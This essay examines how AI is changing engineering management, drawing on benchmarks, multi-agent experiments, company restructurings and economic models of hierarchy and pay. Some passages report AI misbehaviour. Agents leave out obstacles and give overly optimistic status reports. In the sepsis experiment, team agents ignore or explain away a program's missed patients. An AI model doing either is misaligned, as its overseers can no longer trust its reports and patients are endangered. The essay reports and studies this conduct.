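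An engineering manager's job has nine main parts: collecting and reporting status, scheduling and assigning work, choosing between technical proposals, reviewing quality, setting priorities, hiring and assessing engineers, coaching them, settling conflicts, and answering for the result. Jeff Kaufman, who has moved from programming to management twice, describes several of these in *Management is the Near Future* (2025). Good managers explain how a team's work fits into the business, break up projects that are too big for one person, and protect engineers' time. They can also ask useful questions about work they no longer fully understand.

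### Status reports and schedules

The manager at the bank might spend Friday asking each engineer how the card-freezing work is going, then write a summary for the director and move the release date. An AI agent can write the summary from the code changes, test results and messages without asking anyone.

Andy Williamson, the head of a training company, says mid-level managers spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to coordinate people (quoted in Goldman 2026, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*). His figure is an impression rather than a measurement. If it is right and AI made all those meetings unnecessary, a manager would have 1.5 times as much time for everything else, enough to manage nine people instead of six.

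Firms had software for part of this work long before chatbots. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* (Gulati and colleagues, *Management Science*) followed 3,017 listed American firms from 2010 to 2019. Some of them adopted tools such as Jira, in which engineers record what they are working on and everyone can see what is late. In the years after adoption, managers' share of the workforce fell by 3.2 percent compared with firms that had not adopted the tools. In a firm with 1,000 engineers and 201 managers, that is about six fewer managers.

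Gulati and colleagues argue that technology can reduce the number of managers a firm needs by letting each manager supervise more people or by making people need less supervision. They think these tools mainly reduced the need for supervision. Firms that adopted them hired fewer managers per non-manager and asked for fewer skills in job ads for managers. Their ads for other staff put 5 to 7 percent more emphasis on skills for working without close direction. AI could work in both ways, since an agent can show an engineer what a colleague changed yesterday and summarize nine people's work for their manager.

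A 3.2 percent fall is small for tools that share information automatically. Engineers still had to type in their updates. AI could do that for them, so its effect may be larger. But managers may have spent the time they saved on other work, and they could do the same with AI. The firms chose whether to adopt the tools, so other differences between adopters and non-adopters may explain part of the fall. Gulati and colleagues cite earlier research in which firms that invested more in communication technology added management layers instead of cutting them.

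A manager would have to watch for omissions in AI reports. Agents sometimes leave out the obstacle that blocked their work, so a summary based on their own accounts may be too optimistic. The reports may also miss things that engineers tell a manager but would never put in a message, such as that they don't believe the release date.

Agents can already divide up a project and assign the pieces, at least when the workers are other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI project manager read a task description, split the job into eight parts and gave each part to an AI coder. All eight coders ran on the same model, so it hardly mattered which coder got which part. The manager at the bank, by contrast, has to know that one engineer understands payments, another is about to go on leave and a third will resign if she has to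 spend another month building button screens. AI can draft the schedule, but somebody has to give it this information.

### Picking a proposal from a list

*Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AI on both engineers' and managers' work. The benchmark uses more than 1,400 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. There are 764 coding tasks, ranging from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature, and 724 managerial tasks. In a coding task, the model writes code and automatic tests check it. In a managerial task, the model reads several proposals for solving a problem, can look at the existing code, and picks one of the proposals. Its answer counts as correct if the manager on the original job made the same choice.

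In February 2025, the month the benchmark came out, GPT-4.5 solved 20 percent of the coding tasks and 44 percent of the managerial ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*. Deep research, an OpenAI agent and then the best performer, solved about 46 and 51 percent.

These scores make managing look easier than coding, but a model can pick the right proposal by luck and can't write working code by luck. With *n* proposals, guessing scores 1/*n*. Suppose a model knows the answer in a share *k* of the tasks and guesses in the rest. Its score is then

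*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

With four proposals per task, GPT-4.5's 44 percent would mean that it knew the answer only 25 percent of the time.

| | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved | 20% | 46% |
| Managerial tasks solved | 44% | 51% |
| Managerial, without lucky guesses, if there are four proposals | 25% | 35% |
| Managerial, without lucky guesses, if there are five proposals | 30% | 39% |

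After this correction, GPT-4.5 is only slightly better at choosing than at coding, and deep research is worse at it.

Scores on the coding tasks have since risen a lot. On a corrected version of the benchmark from July 2025, OpenAI reports 55 percent for a version of o3. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 81.4 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). The 51 percent on managerial tasks is from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well current models choose. Models can also score low on these tasks for reasons other than poor judgement. OpenAI found that its o4-mini models did badly partly because they did not submit their answers in the required format.

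A perfect score would still leave most of management untested. Before the model sees a managerial task, somebody has noticed the problem, decided it is worth paying to fix, and found people to propose solutions. The model doesn't have to reject every proposal, explain its decision to the people who lost, or deal with the consequences if the fix fails. The original manager's choice is also an imperfect standard, because that manager may have picked a freelancer who had been reliable before, or may have been wrong.

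AI can also make this function less important without getting better at it. If an agent can build a proposal in an hour, the bank can build all three and keep the one that works best. Farach (2026) notes in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* that when parallel trials are easy to run, a question of judgement becomes one of computing. This works only if the differences between the proposals show up quickly and the bank can undo the ones it rejects.

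*SWE-Manager* (2026) puts a small model in the role of technical manager. Agents propose ways to solve a problem, the model selects and combines their proposals, and another agent writes the code.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Suppose the bank's engineers can store the "frozen" mark with either the card or the customer's account. Both designs pass every test today. A year later, the bank wants to let the two holders of a joint account freeze their cards separately, and the design that stores the mark with the account needs a complete rewrite. A manager who sets priorities or approves designs makes many decisions like this.

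Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, tested 14 AI models on 502 such decisions, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine-learning research. The decisions came from records of agents' work. In some cases, two attempts at the same task had gone in different directions and only one had succeeded. In others, an agent had given up on one approach and finished the task with another. The models saw the record only up to the decision and had to choose between the two directions.

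A model got credit only if it chose correctly twice, once with the options in each order, so guessing would score 25 percent. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 percent. The 14 models averaged 62.3 percent when a decisive fact was already visible in the record, but 21.0 percent when the evidence appeared only after a further check or substantial later work.

Reasoning for longer did not help GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score changed by only 0.2 points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, even though it reasoned longest about the decisions it was worst at. Coding skill was also a poor guide to judgement. The four models with the highest scores on a standard coding benchmark were within 4 points of each other on that benchmark but almost 11 points apart on these decisions.

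These results probably understate how well AI makes decisions in general. Many of the questions come from points where an agent had first taken a wrong approach, and Pan and colleagues discarded questions whose answers were too easy to guess from the wording of the options.

It is also unclear whether a good engineering manager would do better, since people may be guessing too if the evidence they need doesn't exist yet. Human reviewers agreed with the benchmark's answers 98.8 percent of the time when they had a clear preference, but they had already seen how each attempt turned out. As Farach points out, the study does not report how often people chose correctly beforehand, and it did not test managers' decisions inside firms.

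The weakness may not be permanent. Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model on explanations from a copy of itself that had been given the right answers. Its score on engineering tasks not used in its training rose from 30.0 to 47.9 percent. They then gave its advice to an agent working on 41 tasks, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.6 to 33.7 percent. With perfect advice, it reached 39.0 percent. The advice covered decisions that had come up in earlier attempts at the same tasks, so Farach compares it to a company's memory rather than to foresight. But much of an experienced manager's judgement may also consist of remembering what went wrong before.

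Setting priorities also means stopping work that isn't worth finishing, which AI currently does badly. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on analytical projects with several stages, in which they had to decide whether the evidence justified moving on. When the right answer was not to proceed, they chose correctly only 10 to 25 percent of the time, and the models that did best overall were hardly better at this than the others. The benchmark also has 40 pairs of decisions in which a model should proceed in one case but not the other, and no model got both right in more than seven pairs.

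An AI manager with this habit would keep the bank's engineers on a failing project. Human managers do that too, so the AI should again be compared with them. But a firm that runs thousands of agents could waste a lot of money before anyone noticed.

### Reviewing the whole and answering for it

The AI project manager and eight coders in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the team could not meet both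 goals and had to decide which mattered more.

Teams made much worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable.

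Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes that a problem is someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on patient records. When they found that it missed patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. These differences in testing the program and in discovering and fixing the problem accounted for 84 percent of the average gap.

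The most effective single change was to make one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. Adding a written safety specification helped further.

| Change to the AI team | Gain in the share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points, which could be chance |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| Named safety lead | 26 points |
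| Safety lead and written specification | 32 points |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 points |

Code review by a separate agent, another coder or the project manager did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Having coders report safety concerns to the project manager did not reliably help either, and it cannot alert the manager to a problem that nobody has looked for.

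A lead whose job is safety will give less weight to cost, so the experiment does not show that a lead makes better decisions overall. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. Combining a lead with a specification nearly closed the gap for four of the five models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.

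The safety lead was an AI agent, so AI can take on part of the responsibility for the result by checking whether the whole product works and fixing it if it doesn't. At the bank, one agent could be responsible for checking whether frozen cards can still be used to pay motorway tolls, whichever agent wrote that code.

The other part is bearing the consequences. However good the models are, the bank still needs a person who answers to the regulator and can be fired over a bad release, so this part will probably stay with people the longest. But it may not keep many managers employed, because the person who answers for card payments could be a director with no managers underneath.

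### Hiring, coaching and settling conflicts

Goldman writes that managers will still be needed to build trust, mentor people and resolve conflicts. Max Martina, who runs a leadership consultancy, tells her that AI will support managers rather than eliminate management layers. These forecasts are plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested AI on these tasks.

AI may already have made hiring harder. OpenAI reported in 2025 that o3 and o4-mini scored nearly perfectly on the coding questions from its research engineer interviews. A firm that hires based on such questions is testing for something AI can do, and candidates interviewed remotely may be using AI to answer them. The manager instead has to test whether a candidate can spot a bad design or notice what an agent left out, which takes longer.

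Assessing engineers has a similar problem. AI can read everything an engineer wrote in a year, which no manager has time to do, but the amount of code is a poor measure of an engineer whose agents wrote most of it. In the Faros data, merged changes rose far more than finished tasks. If the bank based promotions on an AI's count of changes, its engineers would soon produce more changes, whether or not they finished more tasks.

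AI has already taken over part of coaching, since developers with Copilot took fewer of their questions to colleagues. AI might also notice when an engineer has stopped learning, but the manager still has to tell them and give them a harder project.

Some conflicts are technical, and a quick trial of both designs can settle them. Others are about who gets promoted or which team loses an engineer. People accept the outcome of these partly because the manager has the authority to decide and has to live with the result. The agents in the sepsis experiment worked towards shared goals and had no careers to protect, so their group chat is not evidence about this kind of dispute.

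### Three predictions about the order

Drago, in *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, expects AI to replace people from the bottom up. Companies would first hire fewer juniors, because early agents can do simple work but need a person to steer them. As agents improve, companies would need few junior employees or junior managers, and the remaining managers would increasingly supervise agents. Eventually only the top executives would be left, and some boards may replace even them. The essay covers office work at firms with more than about 500 employees, assumes that AI keeps improving, and allows for departments to change at different speeds. Drago has since marked it as out of date in favour of a longer series.

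The fall in junior hiring fits the first step. The later steps depend on higher-ranked work being harder for AI, which is doubtful. Writing a status report, a manager's task, is easier for AI than the payment check that the bank gives to an experienced engineer. Managers can still lose their jobs in the order Drago describes, because a firm with half as many engineers has fewer teams to manage.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, thinks people who coordinate and check others' work are at risk before engineers. In 2026 Cloudflare cut about 20 percent of its workforce while reporting record revenue. "The vast majority of those we laid off last week were measurers," Prince wrote, as quoted by Goldman. He used "measurers" to mean middle managers and staff in finance, legal, internal auditing and revenue recognition. The company kept its "builders", such as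 engineers, and Prince considers its "sellers" relatively safe too.

Prince is probably right that AI can do much of the coordinating early, but the layoffs are weak evidence for it. His category combines middle managers with lawyers and accountants, so we can't tell from it how many engineering managers left. A chief executive also has reason to present job cuts as a sign of progress. Some measurers do work that becomes more important with AI. An internal auditor looks for problems that no single team considers its own, much as the safety lead did in the sepsis experiment.

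Kaufman expects every engineer to become a manager of AI. The skills of a good manager, such as describing a task clearly, giving feedback and judging how much to trust someone's work, also help get good results from a language model. He thinks AI can automate writing code much more easily than deciding which problem to solve or whether a solution is good. Jarred Sumner's work on Bun, where he mostly read agents' output and corrected their instructions, fits this description.

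But Kaufman doubts that engineers will keep this management work beyond the near future. He thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that AI soon becomes very good at management too. People might then be useful mainly for physical work under AI's direction, like a driver following a navigation system. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, an AI project manager already did some of the dividing and assigning of work that Kaufman leaves to engineers, and Pan and colleagues' training results suggest that AI's judgement can improve as well.

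Kaufman's prediction fits the evidence from 2026 best because it separates management tasks from people with the title of manager. Engineers are taking on some of those tasks, and AI is taking over others. An engineering manager's job includes both the easiest and the hardest of the nine functions for AI, so it is likely to change a great deal before AI can do all of it. Firms may still need fewer managers in the meantime.

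The table lists a manager's tasks in the order AI is likely to take them over. This order is a judgement, and it is least certain for coaching, hiring and handling conflicts.

| Function | What AI can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and reporting status | Write reports from code, tests and messages | Hearing what people won't write down |
| Scheduling and assigning work | Split a project among AI agents | Knowing what each engineer can do and wants |
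| Choosing between technical proposals | Pick from a list, or build several and compare them | Choices whose costs appear much later |
| Reviewing quality | Check individual pieces of code, and the whole product if one agent is responsible for it | Deciding what counts as good enough |
| Coaching | Answer technical questions | Noticing who has stopped learning and giving them harder work |
| Hiring and assessing | Summarise an engineer's work | Judging skills that AI doesn't supply |
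| Setting priorities | Choose fairly well when the evidence is already there | Betting on one direction early, and stopping failing work |
| Settling conflicts | Test rival designs | Disputes over promotions, staff and status |
| Answering for the result | Look for faults that no one else owns | Accepting the risk and bearing the consequences |

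## Are software companies removing management layers because of AI?

Software companies are removing management layers, but mostly not because AI already does managers' work. Managers' teams had been growing for years before AI tools spread, and technology companies had added many layers during the pandemic. AI has still encouraged the cuts, because executives expect it to do more coordinating later and need money to pay for it. Meta, which tried exceptionally large teams, has already begun adding managers again.

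### Larger teams before AI

The number of individual contributors per manager at 8,500 small American businesses rose from a little over three in 2019 to nearly six in 2025, according to figures from the payroll company Gusto reported in Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises*. Restaurants and other service businesses changed first, because wages had soared after the pandemic and they needed to cut labour costs. Often, when a manager left, they moved the staff to another manager instead of hiring a replacement, which doesn't require AI.

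Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, reports that the average American manager has 12 direct reports, nearly twice as many as in 2013. He attributes the figure to both the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the polling company Gallup. Gallup is the more likely source, since the Bureau's occupational statistics don't record who reports to whom. Lichtenberg describes AI as a cause of the increase, but ChatGPT did not exist for the first nine of those years. A few managers with very large teams can also raise such an average considerably.

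There is less evidence on engineering managers. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 600 of them for its 2026 report. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, 29 percent had more direct reports, 22 percent had more teams, and 63 percent said their area of responsibility had grown over the past 12 months. To work out how the average number of direct reports changed, we would also need to know how many leaders had lost some.

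About 41 percent of employees told the consultancy Korn Ferry that their company had trimmed management layers in 2025, Goldman reports. The share of companies that did so could be much smaller, because thousands of employees at one large firm can report the same cut.

Software companies had reasons to remove management layers before AI could help. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* found that firms that adopted tools such as Jira in the 2010s needed slightly fewer managers. Companies then added many management layers as they hired rapidly in 2021 and 2022, and O'Reilly notes that managers have been disproportionately likely to lose their jobs in the layoffs since.

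In a 2024 memo, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced an effort to reduce the number of managers, and Google cut its vice president and manager roles by 10 percent that year, according to Axios. Even in March 2025, the best public AI model had a time horizon of only about an hour. In August 2025, *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) cited Amazon as an example of how AI flattens companies, but Amazon had started the year before.

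### What seven million résumés show

Listed companies don't publish their organisation charts, so economists studying whether AI flattens firms in general have to estimate the number of management layers. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) inferred the layers from the online résumés of 7 million employees at 3,128 listed American firms between 2016 and 2023.

Their method infers rank from how people move between jobs. If many of the bank's engineers become senior engineers but hardly any move back, "senior engineer" must rank higher. An algorithm looks for the ranking of all the firm's jobs under which the most moves are promotions. Where several rankings fit the data equally well, moves between the jobs whose order differs are probably sideways, so the algorithm groups those jobs into one layer.

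An earlier version of Ewens and Giroud's paper found that firms had ten layers on average. The revised version, which uses the résumés of 18.1 million employees at 3,454 firms, puts the average at six. The number depends a lot on the data and the method, so changes over time are more informative than the count. These layers are also closer to job grades than to steps in a reporting chain. "Senior software engineer" is among the most common titles in firms' top layers. A company could therefore lose a layer in these data by merging two grades of engineer, without removing any managers.

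Ewens and Giroud then tested whether firms lost management layers as AI jobs became a larger share of their job advertisements. They compared each firm with itself over time and adjusted for its size and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. A rise of 10 percentage points in AI's share was associated with about 6 percent fewer layers, or 0.6 of a layer at a firm with ten. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from a 12 percent fall to a very slight rise. Three other measures of AI adoption were also associated with fewer layers, but they overlap too much to count as independent confirmation.

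The evidence comes only from the 18 percent of firms that changed their number of layers. Three-quarters of those changes added layers, so part of the result could come from AI adopters adding fewer layers than other firms, rather than removing any. The average number of layers across all firms fell during the period, probably because the mix of listed companies changed.

Firms also choose when to invest in AI. A new chief executive might hire AI specialists and remove a management layer in the same year without one causing the other.

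Babina, Fedyk and colleagues also used résumés and job advertisements in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (2022), which they finished two months before ChatGPT's release. They found that as firms invested in AI, the share of junior workers rose, while the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell. The workforce also became more educated.

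Since then, firms that adopted generative AI have instead cut back on juniors, while their senior employment has kept growing. The older AI systems could not write a junior engineer's code, so their effects on hierarchies are a poor guide to the effects of coding agents.

Ewens and Giroud also find a reason AI might not flatten firms. Pharmaceutical companies added about 4 percent more layers after the pandemic began, when they faced a hard new problem and a surge in demand. If cheaper code leads a bank to take on many more projects, or more complicated ones, it may need more layers too.

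### Fifty people per manager at Meta

Meta first flattened its management in 2023, when it asked many managers and directors to become individual contributors or leave, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026). ChatGPT had been out for only a few months, so AI was not yet doing those managers' work.

In January 2026, Meta's executives planned to shrink many teams by 60 percent because they expected AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, which drew on a Reuters investigation. The cuts would come through layoffs and transfers, in one round in May and another in November. The executives had admired start-ups in Asia that built their organisations around AI. But a start-up that has never had middle managers is a doubtful model for a company with more than 70,000 employees,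 because the start-up has less old software to maintain and fewer teams to coordinate.

In March, an internal Meta memo set out a new applied AI unit with one manager for every 50 individual contributors, according to LeadDev's *Meta’s new AI unit takes flat management structures to the extreme* (2026). Meta moved about 7,000 people into the unit, some of them former managers. If all 7,000 were individual contributors, they would need 140 managers at that ratio, compared with about 580 at the national average of 12 direct reports per manager. A manager who talked to each of 50 people for half an hour a week would spend 25 hours a week on those conversations.

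The unit should have been a good place to try this. Its staff were writing coding puzzles and other material to train Meta's models, according to Tech Brew's *Meta's move-fast-and-break-morale era*. People can write puzzles on their own, whereas the engineers who build the bank's payment check have to make their code work with everyone else's.

On May 20, Meta laid off about 10 percent of its workforce, or roughly 8,000 people, with the cuts falling disproportionately on managers. The night before, Mark Zuckerberg had called off planning for another round of layoffs in November. By then employees were in open revolt, convinced that Meta's AI projects were partly meant to replace them.

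Some teams without the 60 percent cuts still shrank by 30 to 40 percent and struggled with their workloads, The Pragmatic Engineer reports. On some teams, Meta had reassigned engineers who knew the systems best to AI training. Several embarrassing outages followed. In one, anybody could take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to change the account's email address.

Meta has since partly reversed this change. It proposed limiting managers to about 20 direct reports, which would require 350 managers instead of 140 for the 7,000 people. In September, it began asking some individual contributors in the unit whether they wanted to manage again, Tronco reports.

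Teams of 50 were probably too big even for work that needs little coordination, but it's hard to tell from Meta's experience. Many employees had not chosen to join the unit and disliked the work, so they might have been unhappy however many managers they had. The limit of 20 is still well above the national average, so Meta has only partly reversed its flattening.

Flat structures may suit software engineering better than most other work. Spicer, a management scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026), says they work best in organisations of experts, who coordinate with one another and follow professional norms. He warns that even in these organisations, less experienced employees get overlooked and managers can burn out. He expects removing management layers to save money at first and cause problems in the medium term.

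### Block, GitLab and others

Block, which makes Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI was making "smaller and flatter teams" possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block's headcount had more than tripled during the pandemic and that the company was under heavy financial pressure. They also quote a data scientist on the Cash App team who saw "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

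*How AI-Native Companies Are Rebuilding the Management Function* (Meyer, 2026) is more positive and counts Block among the companies getting results from organising work around AI. Both accounts could be partly right, since AI may help Block run with fewer managers even if the company would have had to cut jobs anyway. We can't use the number of people laid off to work out how many management layers AI removed.

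In a May letter to customers and investors, GitLab (2026) announced a restructuring that it presented as a response to the opportunity created by AI agents. The plan included "removing up to three layers of management in some functions", as quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison. According to The Next Web's *GitLab cuts 7% of workforce and flattens management*, GitLab also planned to divide research and development into 60 autonomous teams and cut about 7 percent of its roughly 2,580 employees.

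GitLab is removing a lot of layers for such a small job cut. In Ewens and Giroud's data, a firm with 7 percent fewer employees typically has only about 2 percent fewer layers. GitLab is therefore changing how it organises people, not just adjusting to a smaller size. It is harder to say whether AI makes this possible, because GitLab sells tools for building software with AI agents and so has a commercial reason to organise itself around them. Also, "up to three layers in some functions" may mean that most of engineering loses one layer.

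The chief executive of Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, also said the company had too many management layers. In May, Intuit announced 3,000 job cuts, aimed partly at jobs that involved a lot of coordination. Journalists connected the cuts to Intuit's new deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI". Other companies have attributed similar cuts to AI, so the type of job a company cuts is weak evidence of its reasons.

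Chinese technology companies are also removing management layers. *大厂集体向中层“开刀”* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that JD.com's retail arm has merged two management ranks into a third, while Tencent is testing the removal of two ranks in some departments. The article argues that AI lets each manager handle more people and makes it less useful to have someone pass information around.

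It also describes the changes as a way to free up money for AI. Tencent's capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was nearly half its operating profit. Managers whose rank is removed may stay and do the same work under a different title.

Companies often cut staff before AI can replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2 percent had made them because of AI they had introduced. The survey covers all staff, not just managers, but Meta's plan fits the same pattern.

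### Gartner's forecast for 2026

According to Meyer, the research company Gartner forecast in late 2024 that a fifth of organisations would flatten their hierarchies with the help of AI, removing over half of their middle managers' posts before 2027. If those organisations had as many middle managers on average as the others, at least a tenth of all middle management positions would disappear in about two years.

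The forecast is almost certainly wrong, although none of these surveys includes a direct count. Korn Ferry's 41 percent doesn't support it, because employees could say yes if their company had trimmed only one layer, for any reason. A better comparison is the 2 percent of executives who had made large cuts because of AI already in use, though even they may not have removed half of their middle managers. Including cuts made in anticipation of AI raises the share above a fifth, but most of those cuts presumably also affected other staff and removed far fewer than half of the middle managers.

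The trend towards fewer managers was easier to predict because it had been under way for years. Gartner probably misjudged its speed. Meta had the money, the AI models and a chief executive who wanted radical change, but it still abandoned its largest cuts within five months.

### Why AI could make teams smaller first

Economists have usually expected better information technology to flatten firms. In an economic model of the firm called a knowledge hierarchy, workers try problems first and pass the ones they can't solve to someone who knows more. If knowledge becomes easier to obtain, workers can solve more problems themselves, so the firm needs fewer experts and layers above them.

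Xu and colleagues start from the same model but add that AI makes mistakes that look like correct work and that only someone who knows the subject can spot. If AI writes the bank's payment check without handling two transactions that arrive at once, an engineer who has never worked on payments may well approve it. So the bank still needs people with the knowledge that AI seemed to replace, and checking AI's work takes up their time.

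In March 2026, Xu and colleagues reported that in their model, the span of control (the number of workers per expert) first shrinks and only later widens as AI improves. This pattern holds for all four ways the model's firms can use AI.

*AI does the workers' tasks.* A coding agent writes the routine code, and engineers check it and handle the rest. The bank needs fewer engineers, but it needs about as many experts as before because the hard problems remain, so each expert supports fewer engineers. The bank also starts to hire engineers who know more, because they can catch AI's errors without asking an expert. As AI improves, these engineers take fewer problems to experts, so the bank needs fewer experts and each one supports more engineers.

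*AI helps the workers.* An assistant suggests code and explains unfamiliar systems, so the bank can hire engineers who know less. At first, these engineers run into more problems that they can't solve even with the assistant, so the bank needs more experts. Once the assistant is good enough, the engineers need experts much less often.

*AI does the experts' task.* An engineer with a question asks an AI system before asking a person. McKinsey's internal assistant, Lilli, answers questions from the consultancy's junior staff in this way. Getting help becomes easier, so the employer again hires people who know less, and they ask more questions. Human experts answer the questions that AI gets wrong or can't answer. As AI improves further, it answers more of the questions that people used to, but the amount a new recruit needs to know no longer changes.

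*AI helps the experts.* A senior engineer who uses AI to find the relevant code and draft answers can handle more questions a day. The bank responds by hiring less knowledgeable engineers, who have more questions. At first, the extra questions take more time than AI saves, but later the savings are larger.

If the bank has 60 engineers who each pass five problems a week up to experts, and each expert can handle 30 a week, the bank needs ten experts, or one for every six engineers. The other numbers in the table are also invented, to show how the span can widen or narrow.

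| Use of AI | Engineers | Problems for experts each week | Problems each expert can handle | Experts | Engineers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 300 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| Does workers' tasks, early | 40 | 300 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Does workers' tasks, later | 30 | 90 | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Helps workers, early | 60 | 360 | 30 | 12 | 5 |
| Helps workers, later | 60 | 180 | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| Does experts' task, early | 60 | 360 | 30 | 12 | 5 |
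| Does experts' task, later | 60 | 120 | 30 | 4 | 15 |
| Helps experts, early | 60 | 480 | 40 | 12 | 5 |
| Helps experts, later | 60 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 10 |

The fall in junior hiring fits the case in which AI does the workers' tasks. Babina and colleagues' older evidence is harder to fit to any of the four cases. The share of juniors grew, which would make sense if early AI mainly did or supported experts' work, but then recruits should have become less educated, and they actually became more educated.

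Surveys show that managers have been getting more direct reports, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that spans shrink first, because an expert in the model doesn't have to be a manager. At a software company, the person who solves the hard problems is often a staff engineer with no direct reports. If a company removed engineering managers while promoting more staff engineers, the remaining managers' teams would grow and each expert would support fewer engineers. Testing the model would require counting the people who answer engineers' questions and check their work, which none of the surveys do.

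The model also doesn't predict how many years the early stage will last. Xu and colleagues assume that a more capable AI doesn't automatically make fewer mistakes. If reliability improves quickly, or if AI agents can check one another's work as well as they did for Bun, the early stage could be short, or firms that adopt AI late could skip it. In the sepsis experiment, however, having another agent review the code did not reliably help, so firms can't yet count on such checks.

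If the model is right, the worst time for a company to remove experienced people is just after it adopts AI, when there is more work to check and experts are still needed. Xu and colleagues warn that flattening early can create bottlenecks in quality control and in handling unusual problems. Meta's overloaded teams and outages look like an example, but the company had also reassigned many of the engineers who did the work, so having fewer managers may not have been the main cause.

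## Why do managers earn more than the people they manage?

Economists have at least five explanations for why managers earn more than engineers, and several may be true at once. But they lead to different forecasts of what happens to the remaining managers' pay when a firm removes a layer of management. If custom sets pay, removing a layer lowers pay at the top. If managers earn more because their decisions affect many people, removing a layer should raise the pay of those who stay, because they run larger teams.

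In standard economic theory, competition between employers pushes each person's pay towards the value of what they add to output. That value is hard to observe when the person is a manager who writes no code.

### A customary step at each layer

In 1957, the Nobel-winning economist Herbert Simon proposed a model that explains managers' pay without using their productivity. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978) restates the model, which assumes only that culture fixes the average ratio between managers' salaries and those of their immediate subordinates. If this pay ratio is *v* and there are *N* layers of managers, the top manager earns *v*^*N* times as much as an engineer.

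*Compensation and Span of Control in Hierarchical Organizations* (Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás, 2002) reports that Simon considered a pay ratio of 1.5 reasonable. *New ways to slice the pie* (Kemp-Benedict, 2017) cites a ratio of about 1.3 for American firms in 1969 and 1975. The table uses 1.4 and gives each manager's pay as a multiple of an engineer's.

| | Four layers | Three layers, same ratio | Three layers, same pay at the top |
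|---|---|---|---|
| First-line manager | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.57 |
| Second layer | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| Third layer | 2.74 | 2.74 | 3.84 |
| Fourth layer | 3.84 | none | none |

When the firm with 1,000 engineers doubles the number of people each manager supervises from six to twelve and loses a layer of management, the top manager's pay falls by 29 percent, from 3.84 to 2.74 times an engineer's. If the firm instead halves the number of engineers, it keeps all four layers, so managers' pay doesn't change relative to an engineer's.

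Few chief executives would accept a 29 percent cut. The custom might be to keep the top salary the same rather than the ratio between levels, in which case each of the three remaining steps in pay has to be larger and first-line managers earn 12 percent more than before. We can't tell from Simon's assumption whether companies would give up the customary ratio or the customary top salary.

Managers as a group receive much less when each has more reports. If each manager has six reports, the firm spends 31 cents on managers for every dollar on engineers. With twelve reports each, it spends 13 cents if the ratio stays the same and 15 cents if the top salary does. Kemp-Benedict sees this as a motive for flattening the hierarchy, since a firm can change responsibilities more easily than it can renegotiate salaries.

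The main evidence for Simon's model is that chief executives earn more at larger firms, which have more layers of management. If managers earn 1.5 times as much as their direct reports and each has three direct reports, which Simon also thought reasonable, a firm twice as large would pay its chief executive 29 percent more. If managers earn 1.4 times as much and each has six direct reports, it would pay 14 percent more. American studies typically find a difference of about 19 percent.

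The model is less accurate for very high pay. Economics from the Top Down's *A Second Look at Hierarchy* (2020) gives the example of McDonald's, which had about 375,000 employees in 2016 and a chief executive who earned some 600 times as much as its average worker. With a ratio of 1.4 and a span of six, the model would give him only about 11 times the pay of the lowest layer. Kemp-Benedict attributes much of the growth in pay at the top to share awards, which his version of the model leaves out.

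### Decisions that affect a whole team

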